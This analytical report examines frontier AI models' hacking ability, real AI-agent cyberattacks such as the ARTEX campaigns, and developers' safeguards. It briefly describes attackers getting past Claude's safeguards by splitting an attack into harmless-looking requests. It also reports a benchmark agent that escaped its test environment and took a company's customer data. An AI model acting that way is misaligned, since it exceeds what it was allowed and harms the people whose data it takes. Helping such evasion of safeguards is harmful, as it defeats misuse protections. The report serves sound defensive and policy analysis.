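The researchers also tested whether the models could exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine and that Mozilla had since repaired. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts. The test copy of Firefox lacked the sandbox that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, so these results don't show that Mythos Preview could break into a real user's machine.

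The researchers also ran models against about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control of what the program does next. They gave each model one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at level 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, a little over twice as many, and a handful at levels 3 and 4. It also reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets, which neither older model did on any target.

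Two tests from outside Anthropic gave similar results, although Anthropic's staff ran the Claude models on them. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of 898 flaws within two hours each, while Opus 4.6 exploited 15. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview gained full control of the browser component for 21 of 41 flaws. No other model did this with the standard scaffold, but one did it twice with a proprietary scaffold.

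Such a large jump seems to count against the by-product claim, since gradual gains in general capability would not be expected to increase exploits tenfold. The model's other results help to resolve this. A post on Hugging Face's forum, *Claude Mythos Preview*, compares Anthropic's figures for the two models. The post is a weak source, but *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the same scores for CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws.

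| Test | Main skill | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Fall in failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Software engineering | 53.4% | 77.8% | 52% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Working with command-line tools | 65.4% | 82.0% | 48% |
| CyberGym | Reproducing known flaws | 66.6% | 83.1% | 49% |
| GPQA Diamond | Scientific reasoning | 91.3% | 94.6% | 38% |

Mythos Preview failed about half as often as Opus 4.6 on both coding and CyberGym. An improvement of that size can also produce the jump in success rate on ExploitGym, from 1.7% for Opus 4.6 to 17.5% for Mythos Preview. Suppose an exploit takes ten equally hard steps and the model gets one try at each. To match those rates, Opus 4.6 would have to complete each step 66% of the time and Mythos Preview 84% of the time. The chance of failing a step therefore falls by about half, from 34% to 16%. It also falls by about half if an exploit takes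 five steps or twenty.

This calculation is a rough model of how exploits work. It shows that a general improvement alone could have produced the jump, but not that it was the cause.

Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack, but the model could still have learned about exploits from security writing in its training text. It probably did, because it referred to published walkthroughs in a few tests on known flaws. Some of its programming tasks may also have involved security bugs. The claim suits Anthropic, too, since people are less likely to blame a company for an ability it did not set out to create. AISI's tests confirmed the advance, but such tests cannot show how a model acquired its skills.

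The close match between GPT-5.5 and the early version of Mythos Preview does not settle the question either. Two companies could equally reach the same level at about the same time because hacking skill follows general progress or because both had trained for it.

### What correlations can establish

If hacking skill follows general capability, the two should rise together. METR's time horizon for software tasks and AISI's for cyber tasks do rise at similar rates, with the first doubling every 4.2 months and the second every 4.7 months. Both figures exclude Mythos Preview, though the two sets of models differ slightly.

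Adding Mythos Preview shortens the software figure only to 4 months, even though the model was far above AISI's cyber trend. This may be because its hacking improved more than its software engineering. But one model has a limited effect on a fitted trend, and Mythos Preview was close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

Similar growth rates are weak evidence of a common cause. If two quantities each double at a steady rate, their logarithms rise in straight lines and correlate perfectly, whatever makes them grow. A developer's hacking scores would also correlate with its number of employees if both grew exponentially. Two separate teams, one training models to code and the other training them to hack, could produce the same growth in coding and hacking scores.

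Comparing many models is more useful. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a method for checking whether safety tests measure anything other than general capability. They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled each test's scores to an average of zero and a variance of one so that tests with widely spread scores would not dominate.

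They then found the set of weights that makes the weighted sum of the scores vary as much as possible between models. Statisticians call this the first principal component. If z_ij is model i's rescaled score on test j, and w_j is the weight of that test, the model's general capability score is

C_i = w_1·z_i1 + w_2·z_i2 + … + w_12·z_i12

This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' scores. Ren and colleagues then compared how the models ranked on C with how they ranked on each safety test, using Spearman's correlation:

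ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on general capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5 on a cyber test. Two models' ranks differ by one, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. The value of ρ ranges from −1 for exactly opposite rankings to 1 for identical rankings.

The cyber test measured knowledge that could help an attacker. Its scores were reversed so that more hazardous knowledge counted as less safe, and the reversed scores had a correlation of −0.86 with general capability. More capable models therefore tended to know considerably more about hacking. By comparison, the average correlation between pairs of general tests was 0.675.

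The result is now mainly of historical interest because it covers knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack, and comes from models of 2024 or earlier. The models also differed so much in size that almost any difficult test would separate them. One had half a billion parameters, and another combined eight components of about 22 billion each. Hazardous cyber knowledge was as closely related to the computing power used in training as to general capability, so both kinds of score may simply have risen with the size of the training run.

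Later studies of general tests also find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variation in ten tests across 156 models to a single factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds an even stronger one, at 90%, but almost no correlation (0.04) between one coding test and one test of difficult general knowledge. That correlation may mean very little, because the study accepted pairs of tests with as few as five models in common. With five models, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.04 runs from about −0.87 to 0.89.

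In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested how much of the common factor reflects release dates. The study covers 421 model configurations, but its main analysis uses the 96 with scores on all 12 tests. Release date explained about half the variation in the common factor. When Zhu subtracted from each score what the release date predicted and repeated the analysis, the factor's share of the variation that the tests have in common fell by 14.9 percentage points, from 74.5% to about 60%. A model that is unusually good at one task for its release date therefore tends to be unusually good at others too.

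Zhu's set includes no cyber tests, but it has four tests that imitate paid professional work. These did not form a separate group, but three factors usually predicted a model's scores on them slightly better than one general score did. Hacking could be similar, with a strong link to general capability but some variation that a general score misses. To find out, researchers would have to apply Zhu's adjustment to cyber tests and see whether models that code unusually well for their date also hack unusually well.

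### Good general models that cannot hack

The clearest apparent counterexamples come from CyScenarioBench, Irregular's benchmark of complete attacks. Meta's Muse Spark scored 0%, as Gemini 3 Pro had earlier, while Mythos Preview scored 29.2%. The developers published these figures, but Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that they are comparable.

Gemini 3 Pro is the weaker counterexample because it belongs to an earlier generation. Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro by April 2026. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Mythos Preview substantially outperformed even that model on several popular tests in Anthropic's comparison.

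Release dates cannot explain Muse Spark's score, because Meta launched it on 8 April 2026, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark*, one day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Meta may have trained it less on security, or it may have been weaker in general. If it was weaker in general, the all-or-nothing scoring would exaggerate the gap. If an attack had ten equally difficult steps, Mythos Preview's score would mean it completed each step 88% of the time. A model that completed each step 60% of the time would finish fewer than one attack in a hundred and would probably score 0%.

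It would be stronger evidence against the by-product claim if two models did equally well on general tests but one was much better at hacking. The figures for Muse Spark and Mythos Preview do not establish this, because the evidence here does not show that the two models had equal general capability.

*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that Code World Model, which specialises in programming, had cyber results comparable to or below those of other open models. This counts against the simplest version of the claim, that coding skill alone makes a model unusually good at hacking, but it is compatible with the idea that hacking also needs broad reasoning and planning.

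### Special training and scaffolds

OpenAI also has a version of GPT-5.5 called GPT-5.5-Cyber, which Epoch AI includes in its collection of results. A developer can make a cyber version by training a model further, by letting it refuse less often, or both, and the name does not indicate which OpenAI did. The model's existence therefore does not by itself show that hacking needs special training.

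A good scaffold can make a weak model look skilled. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around a model with only 1.2 billion parameters. The system also searched code for suspicious patterns, used a collection of human-written exploits and checked automatically for crashes. It found all nine flaws planted in a target program. Without these handmade parts, the model found no flaw that a crash could confirm and pointed to the right line of code for only two, so most of the skill had come from the people who built the system.

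Scaffolds also affect how well strong models perform. Riegler and colleagues cite a comparison in which the same model solved between 20% and 80% of a set of command-line tasks, depending on the scaffold. Some of the apparent growth in models' hacking ability may therefore come from the software around them.

However, the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview must have come from the models rather than their scaffolds. Both models used an identical scaffold on ExploitBench, and both used Claude Code with the same instructions on ExploitGym.

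General models do much worse at finding flaws in web applications. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) built five realistic applications, including an online shop and a bank, with 118 flaws in total. In the main comparison, they had Claude Code test the applications in four set-ups. They also tried Gemini 3.1 Pro in the third set-up.

| Set-up | Flaws found, of 118 | Share |
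|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with a simple instruction | 17 | 14% |
| Claude Code with extra security tools | 36 | 31% |
| Claude Code with tools and a professional testing procedure | 83 | 70% |
| Claude Code with a fixed procedure and automatic checks | 68 | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools and a professional testing procedure | 48 | 41% |

These totals, which add up the results for the five applications, are higher than the 4–8% and 10–19% that the paper's summary gives for the first two set-ups. By either set of figures, the model found few flaws until the researchers gave it a procedure. Part of the procedure was to compare what different users could see, which provides the signal of success that web flaws otherwise lack.

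Dahiya and colleagues conclude that cybersecurity needs specialised models. They built two by training an open 80-billion-parameter model on tens of thousands of examples of attack and defence. In the set-up with automatic checks, these models found about as many web flaws as Claude Code. This result supports better scaffolds much more than it supports training specialised models for attackers.

Their specialised defence model did have an advantage on another task, correctly judging whether a piece of code was vulnerable in about 131 of 150 cases, against 125 for the best general model, OpenAI's Codex 5.3. It also raised fewer false alarms. This is modest evidence that special training can help, because the lead was about six correct answers and the model's own developers ran the test.

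Refusals complicate these results because a model that will not attempt a task looks the same as one that cannot do it. GPT-5.4 refused to continue in two or three of every five runs. Dahiya and colleagues also tried to test Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 but could not finish because their requests kept being refused as a security risk. Their findings are about general models that were no longer the best at hacking.

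Written advice alone may not help much. In *When Skills Don't Help* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 15 offensive challenges with and without written procedures, which made no detectable difference. But the model already succeeded 78% of the time without them, and with only 45 of the 180 runs in each condition, a rise to 90% would usually have gone undetected. The scaffold that Dahiya and colleagues used did more than give advice. It also managed user accounts and checked results for the model.

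### What a developer could leave out

The evidence supports the weak form of the by-product claim better than the strong form. General improvement can plausibly explain most of Mythos Preview's advance, though scaffolds and special training can also improve a model's results. The claim that general training alone is enough still depends on Anthropic's account of its own training.

If a developer stopped training its model on hacking tasks, the model would probably lose little ordinary coding ability, but it would be less useful to security teams. If Anthropic's account is right, Mythos Preview became good at writing exploits without such training, so stopping might not remove much of the danger.

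Removing security material from the training text would go further, but it would also do more harm to the model's ordinary programming. To avoid memory errors and faulty permission checks, programmers need to know how they arise. A model that had never learned about them would write less secure code and could not fix these flaws in other people's code. Researchers have also tried to make trained models forget hazardous knowledge, a technique called unlearning. They use the knowledge test that Ren and colleagues studied to check whether it works, but a model with a low score might still be able to work out an attack by reading the code.

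The developer might try to keep the ability to find flaws and leave out the ability to exploit them. Most programmers need only enough evidence to know that something needs fixing, and a crash is often enough. Taking full control of the program helps an attacker much more than it helps them. But Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms partly because it could write exploits, so a model without that skill would leave engineers with more reports to check by hand.

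Dahiya and colleagues argue that a developer cannot optimise one model for both attack and defence, because a cautious defensive model will refuse to write exploits. If so, a developer could sell a defensive model with little offensive value. But a model that refuses to write exploits may still be capable of it, and someone with the model's parameters may be able to train the refusal away. Mythos Preview also performed well at both finding and exploiting flaws, which is evidence against a strict division between attack and defence.

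The best test would be to train two copies of a frontier model, one with security tasks and one without, and compare how well they code and hack. That would be very expensive, and smaller models might not hack well enough for a useful comparison. Developers that add security training late could run a cheaper test by comparing saved copies from just before and just after that training, and publish both sets of results. If the earlier copy hacked nearly as well, leaving the training out would protect very few people, and the developer would have to rely on controlling how customers used the model.

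## What attackers have done with AI so far

A model's hacking skill adds to the danger only if attackers use it to do something they could not do before, to work faster, or to attack more victims. To assess this uplift, investigators compare what an attacker achieved with a model to what the same attacker would have achieved without it. They cannot observe the second outcome, so they estimate it from the attacker's earlier operations or from how long people take to do the same work.

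Uplift can take four forms:

- New techniques: the attacker uses a method that human attackers did not have.
- Speed: the attacker does the same work in less time, which leaves defenders less time to respond.
- Scale: the attacker reaches more victims with the same staff.
- Lower skill: someone succeeds at an attack that used to need an expert.

If a gang that already breaks in with stolen passwords uses AI agents to try them at 200 companies at once, it attacks more companies but uses the same technique.

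A quick attack is not by itself a sign that the attackers used AI, because skilled groups were already fast. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (2026) describes two groups that were particularly quick to exploit a flaw that became public in December 2025. The security company CrowdStrike attributed their speed to watching for newly published flaws and preparing tools in advance.

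### The first reported campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers it called GTG-1002 had used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to attack several technology firms and government agencies that September. People did as little as 10% to 20% of the work, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025), which collects comments from analysts at the think tank ASPI.

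If staff time were the group's only limit, cutting the human share of the work to 20% would let it run five times as many attacks, and cutting it to 10% would allow ten times as many. Both figures are upper estimates because they count everything Claude did as useful work that people would otherwise have done by hand, but experienced intruders already automate much of their scanning with ordinary scripts.

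The campaign is weak evidence that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs. Jason Van der Schyff of ASPI attributes it to operators who knew how to get past Claude's safeguards, rather than to an unusually powerful model. The operators apparently did this by splitting the attack into small requests that looked harmless.

Outsiders also had little evidence to check Anthropic's account against. Only Anthropic's own monitoring had picked up the activity, and the company did not explain how it had detected the hackers or traced them to China. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026), Anthropic's report contained no technical traces that other defenders could look for, and independent researchers disputed it for that reason.

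A criminal case a few months later provides better evidence, because investigators recovered a forensic record. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a single operator used a similar set-up to break into nine Mexican government agencies. That is a lot for one person in that time, but nobody knows what the operator could have done without AI, so it is hard to tell how much AI helped.

Attackers were also working faster. In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and carry out the theft of thousands of third parties' login credentials in under six hours, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). When Google published the case in September, it had not yet seen attackers run a fully autonomous operation against real targets.

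### What ARTEX is and how it spread

ARTEX is a scaffold, not a model, and a developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on GitHub in July 2026 for security teams to use on systems they have permission to attack. According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), the operator enters a target and an objective, and a planning agent breaks the objective into tasks. Worker agents carry out the tasks with ordinary security tools and record what they find in a shared graph, so the planner can build on earlier discoveries or abandon a failed route.

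The operator also chooses the model. *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) reports that ARTEX connects to Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, Grok and the Chinese models DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. An operator can tell the agents to stick to authorised targets, but the software does not enforce this, according to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions.

Attackers began using ARTEX within weeks. In early October CrowdStrike linked it to a break-in at a South Korean finance company. Autumn-27 denied involvement and withdrew the code. By then GitHub users had made more than 12,000 copies, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that the security company Infrawatch counted more than 130 variants in late November.

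The number of ARTEX servers is a poor estimate of the number of attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reports that Censys, an internet-scanning company, found 1,465 machines with publicly accessible ARTEX control panels. About 650 had identical configurations and were in two hosting blocks, leaving roughly 815 that looked separate. Only 155 also ran other software that Censys classes as a threat. Some of the rest may belong to legitimate testers, and the count would miss careful attackers who hide their panels.

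Some break-ins with ARTEX were not misuse either. During a benchmark, a researcher's agent escaped from its test environment and took customer data from the software company WorkOS without anyone intending it to.

Withdrawing one scaffold would not have stopped this kind of attack, because several others are free to download. Talos found more than 700 reachable copies of one of them, PentAGI.

### Three hours to privileged access

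Microsoft attributed a break-in at ConnectWise, which sells software to IT support firms, to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. The group had obtained login credentials belonging to ConnectWise's applications and used them to try to sign in to more than 2,250 Microsoft 365 environments of client organisations, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. Microsoft said that in several of its attacks, the group gained administrator powers less than three hours after first targeting the victim.

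The number of victims is much less certain than the number of attempts. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) quotes Microsoft as writing that "the majority of the targeting wasn't successful". Microsoft gave no count of compromised customers. The security company Huntress saw sign-in activity at almost 1,000 tenants, with successful sign-ins at more than 300. The FBI has said that the breach enabled access to more than 2,250 tenants, but Microsoft gave that number for attempts.

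ARTEX's contribution is hard to separate from that of the stolen credentials. The same group also made more than 151,000 attempts to guess passwords at eight organisations, and all of them failed, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026). Huntress noticed that the successful sign-ins went through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, like "a script working from a target list". An ordinary script could have made those sign-ins. The agents probably helped more after entry, when the intruder had to work out what each stolen identity was allowed to do.

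Google's findings on an overlapping campaign support this. @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡* (2026) reports that the attackers usually took about four hours to get from the first compromised account to deep access, and 15 minutes in the fastest case. In one intrusion, ARTEX generated 27 logged events in 23 seconds while checking its permissions. But its agents seem to have overwritten one another's work when pursuing the same goal, and security software blocked some of their attempts to move to other machines.

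An attack that uses fast AI agents can still take weeks. In a campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, the attackers broke in by hand, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. Their agents later moved between machines, collected passwords and copied a database in less than an hour, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). A security team would have had less than an hour to interrupt the agents, but a team that looked for intruders once a week would have had a chance to find the attackers before the agents started.

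### More than 200 targets in 11 days

The best evidence of greater scale comes from Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group that CrowdStrike has tracked since 2021. Over 11 days starting on 17 October 2026, the group used a single ARTEX controller against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, defence companies and telecom providers.

CrowdStrike confirmed activity after entry at nine of the organisations, or about 4%, which is a minimum. It told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 had been compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). That estimate includes organisations where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attack succeeded. The company also sells protection against such attacks.

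CrowdStrike had never seen Vapor Panda use AI tools before, so this case comes close to comparing the same attacker with and without AI. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, said that the group was already sophisticated and could now target hundreds of organisations at once, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. It also attacked industries that CrowdStrike had not seen it target before. New orders or more staff could explain part of the expansion, but a person working by hand issues up to 40 commands an hour, by Meyers' estimate, while ARTEX could issue more than 1,500.

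Agents waste many of their commands, so a 37-fold increase in commands does not mean that results grew as much. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens, roughly 19 times the 73.1 million used in GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, AISI's simulated network. The targets were too different for a fair comparison, but the figures suggest that attackers can partly make up for a weaker model by letting it try many more things.

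People still made important contributions. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a file taken from the body's mail server in 2022. The file contained login keys that the body had probably never replaced. The agent used them to read mailboxes, where it found settings for connecting to the internal network. It then got into the network with another key, which the operator said came from a 2024 leak. The agent linked these steps, but might have got nowhere without material that somebody had collected years earlier.

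### Cheap attacks and unskilled attackers

The attacks on South Korean financial firms are the most suggestive evidence that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs. They targeted at least nine banks, and the attacker may be a 26-year-old working from Guangdong, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026). The FBI says the attacks exposed the data of about 67,000 people.

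Nobody has established how skilled the suspect was to begin with. In one session he asked for help with a security researcher's résumé, so he may have had some training. The FBI and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, both think ARTEX lets less capable criminals carry out complex attacks. That is plausible, but proving it would require a record of the same people failing without AI.

The clearest evidence of what such attackers achieve comes from ten ARTEX servers that they carelessly left exposed. Check Point found the servers' entire databases open to the internet, including the operators' instructions and the agents' messages. Operators mostly set a goal and then asked about progress, according to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026).

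In one campaign, two ARTEX systems spent about two weeks attacking ten services that distribute iPhone apps outside Apple's store. Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026) reports that they stole more than 300 certificates for signing apps, three of which were usable. The agents processed about 36 billion tokens, for which the attacker paid an estimated $700 to $1,500, or two to four cents per million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy costs about $2.30 per million, and at that price the campaign would have cost about $83,000.

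Another operator targeted sites that trade accounts for Chinese mobile games. In five days the agents collected more than 190,000 sets of login data. About 3.3% of a sample still worked, which suggests around 6,000 usable accounts.

In the third campaign, the attacker used agents to try to steal cryptocurrency. Agents working on 292 objectives exchanged 400,791 messages and reported 230 security findings, but the attacker made no money. The agents could find weaknesses in bulk but had a harder time telling whether they had succeeded, and they sometimes mistook a server's normal reply for proof that they had taken the money. The sites they broke into still had to clean up after the intrusions.

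### An attack with no human in the loop

On 16 November Google reported that it had for the first time seen attackers find and exploit flaws without human involvement. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes the evidence, which came from an exposed server running a scaffold called exploit_agent. The scaffold identifies the flaw that a software update repairs, then writes and runs an exploit for it. The operator seems to have been interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

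This is mainly an increase in speed. The software's maker has already found the flaw and published a fix, so the attacker has to exploit the flaw before users install it. A file on the server described the system as a pilot, and Google's account does not separate what the operator stole with exploit_agent from what the operator stole by other means.

Google also counted 22 exploits in August 2026 for flaws that the software's maker did not yet know about, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. One would expect such an increase if AI were finding new flaws for attackers, but this is one month's figure, and the count does not show which attackers used AI.

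### Attacks on governments

Several governments disclosed attacks in November, and officials were more definite about the damage than about the tools the attackers used. ABC News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack, warns some services may go offline* (2026) covers the three best-known cases. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* adds details about Canada and the European Commission. Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* covers an attack on Greece's foreign ministry.

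| Victim | What officials confirmed | What is inferred or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | It detected an "AI generated cyber campaign" on 22 October and temporarily shut down several applications | CERT-EU reportedly detected ARTEX; model unknown |
| UK Department for Work and Pensions | AI tools enabled an attack that forced some services offline in late November | Attacker, scaffold and model unknown |
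| Canadian government | Someone breached the foreign ministry's system for export permits; AI tools appear to have been involved | Attacker, scaffold, model and any theft of data unknown |
| Greek foreign ministry | A known Chinese group was responsible | The newspaper infers that this was Vapor Panda, using ARTEX and DeepSeek |

The British case rests on a statement by the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who was also arguing for international safeguards on AI at the time. He offered no technical evidence in public, though he may well be right about the attack. Canada did not link its breach to the attacks in Britain or Brussels, so there is no good reason to treat the three as one campaign.

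Investigators can often recognise an AI agent from its behaviour, such as issuing 27 commands in 23 seconds, which is too fast for a person. They can rarely tell which model the agent used. In the campaign against schools and universities, the model ran on the attackers' own server, and the program on the victim's machine contained no AI and only carried out commands. A ministry attacked this way would see the commands but couldn't identify the model unless someone gained access to the attackers' server.

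Other reports claim more than the evidence supports. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* says that the attackers who stole data from three American intelligence agencies, including the CIA, "apparently" used ARTEX. Czechia's digital agency and the US Treasury's financial crimes unit took systems offline in November, but Help Net Security's report does not attribute those incidents to AI.

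### The sceptical reading

Sceptics can accept all these findings and still doubt that much has changed. Microsoft says ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). ARTEX's bursts of requests stand out in a victim's logs, and by default it doesn't hide them. The NCSC reached a similar conclusion about agent-based attacks in general. Many of the victims had weak passwords or no second login step, according to UA.News' *More than 800 exposed systems with Artex tool found online*.

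Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, agrees that attackers are mostly going after "known, unfixed issues", but much faster and at much greater scale, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. This is the better reading. The sceptics are right that there is no good evidence of new techniques, but new techniques are only one of the four forms of uplift. Organisations have left old weaknesses unfixed partly because no attacker had time to look for them all. That neglect is much more dangerous when an attacker can check thousands of organisations for a few hundred dollars.

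Noisy traffic is a limitation for attackers, but how much it helps defenders depends on how quickly they react. One agent took five minutes to go from searching public code for leaked credentials to taking data, so a team that reads its alerts the next morning would be too late to stop such a theft.

Investigators may also overestimate how noisy and clumsy attackers are, because those are mostly the ones they catch. Check Point learned so much from ten ARTEX servers because the operators had left them unsecured. On the other hand, most of the companies that publish these findings sell defences and benefit when customers are alarmed. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in only part of October. Some of that increase may have come from CrowdStrike learning to recognise ARTEX.

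### Frontier models, open-weight models or scaffolds

The argument about frontier developers depends on whose models did the harm.

| Case | Scaffold | Models |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Claude Code | Claude |
| South Korean banks | ARTEX and Claude Code | Mainly DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 |
| Storm-0940 | ARTEX | Not named |
| Vapor Panda | ARTEX | Mostly DeepSeek, plus one unidentified commercial model |
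| Ten exposed servers | ARTEX | Mostly DeepSeek Flash models; American models configured on three |
| French websites | exploit_agent | Several frontier and local models, not named |

Only GTG-1002 clearly depended on a frontier model of its time. The attacks of autumn 2026 relied mainly on DeepSeek's open-weight models, which trail the frontier, run in a scaffold that anyone could download. None of the reports names GPT-6 Astra or Mythos 5 as an attacker's model, but some of the models were not identified and could have been either one.

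News reports can exaggerate Anthropic's part in the South Korean attacks. Several say that the suspect used Claude, but Claude Code can also run other companies' models. CrowdStrike found that he had used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026). Anthropic certainly supplied part of the scaffold, but it is unclear how much its model contributed.

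Attackers still want frontier models. One Chinese espionage group used Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex to write exploit scripts and deceptive emails. Criminals also break into companies' cloud accounts to use their AI services and resell the access, which has cost some victims as much as $1 million. But the operator of one of Check Point's ten servers switched from Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to more permissive Chinese models after triggering Opus's safeguards.

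It is harder to determine how much the scaffold contributed, because nobody has published a comparison of the same attacker and model with and without ARTEX. Dahiya and colleagues found that Claude Code located five times as many web flaws when it had tools and a professional procedure, so the scaffold's contribution could be large. But a scaffold still needs a model to interpret what the tools find and choose the next step.

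Doubling what Anthropic and OpenAI spent on preventing misuse in 2026 would probably have stopped few of the attacks that ran on DeepSeek. These attacks support the premise that attackers can obtain and use offensive capabilities, but they are poor evidence that the frontier companies' neglect was to blame. Such attackers could get the capabilities of the frontier companies' models by stealing access to them, getting around their safeguards, or downloading an open-weight model that has caught up.

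## Whether safeguards and restricted access can hold back misuse

Anthropic's safeguards limited the attacker's use of Opus 5.5, but the attacker switched to Chinese models and continued the attack. Safeguards and restricted access can prevent an attack outright only while attackers have no comparable model to use. Their value therefore depends on how well they work and how long the developer's lead lasts.

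### When a model counts as too dangerous

OpenAI compares each model with levels of danger that it defined in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels for cyber.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires of itself |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove limits on the scale of cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Guard the model's parameters and have strong safeguards against misuse before release |
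| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal | Have safeguards during development too, and halt development until it has specified what they must achieve |

Both levels concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most cybercrime does far less damage. A model rated below High could still help a gang rob small companies, although OpenAI says its safety measures also address lesser harms.

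OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that its models' success rate on capture-the-flag tasks rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. The company began to plan as if each new model might reach the High level of cyber capability.

OpenAI first applied its High level for cyber capability to GPT-5.3-Codex, on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), past attacks causing severe harm had all needed three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating a whole attack and working consistently. OpenAI had a test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. But the tests were easier than real attacks on hardened targets, and the model solved none of the challenges in Irregular's CyScenarioBench. OpenAI had no proof that the model had reached the High level, but applied the safeguards because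 it could not rule this out.

Astra reached the next level, Critical, seven months later. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that level, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra met the definition. OpenAI reports that in its experts' tests, the model broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system through previously unknown flaws. By then, OpenAI had retired two of the three tests from February because recent models scored so well on them, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A developer that relies on fixed tests to decide what is dangerous may have to replace them several times in two years.

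In 2025 OpenAI had also not yet specified what safeguards a Critical model would need, and it expected to update the framework before it built one. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on 19 August that a new version was in preparation, less than two weeks before OpenAI declared Astra Critical. OpenAI then judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. If OpenAI wrote the standard while it was building the safeguards, the standard did little to constrain that decision. When the 2025 version came out, the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already objected that the framework was not much of a commitment and that OpenAI had yet to work out its response to Critical models.

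When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, by contrast, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company first needed safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs, and that it would test them on a less dangerous Opus model.

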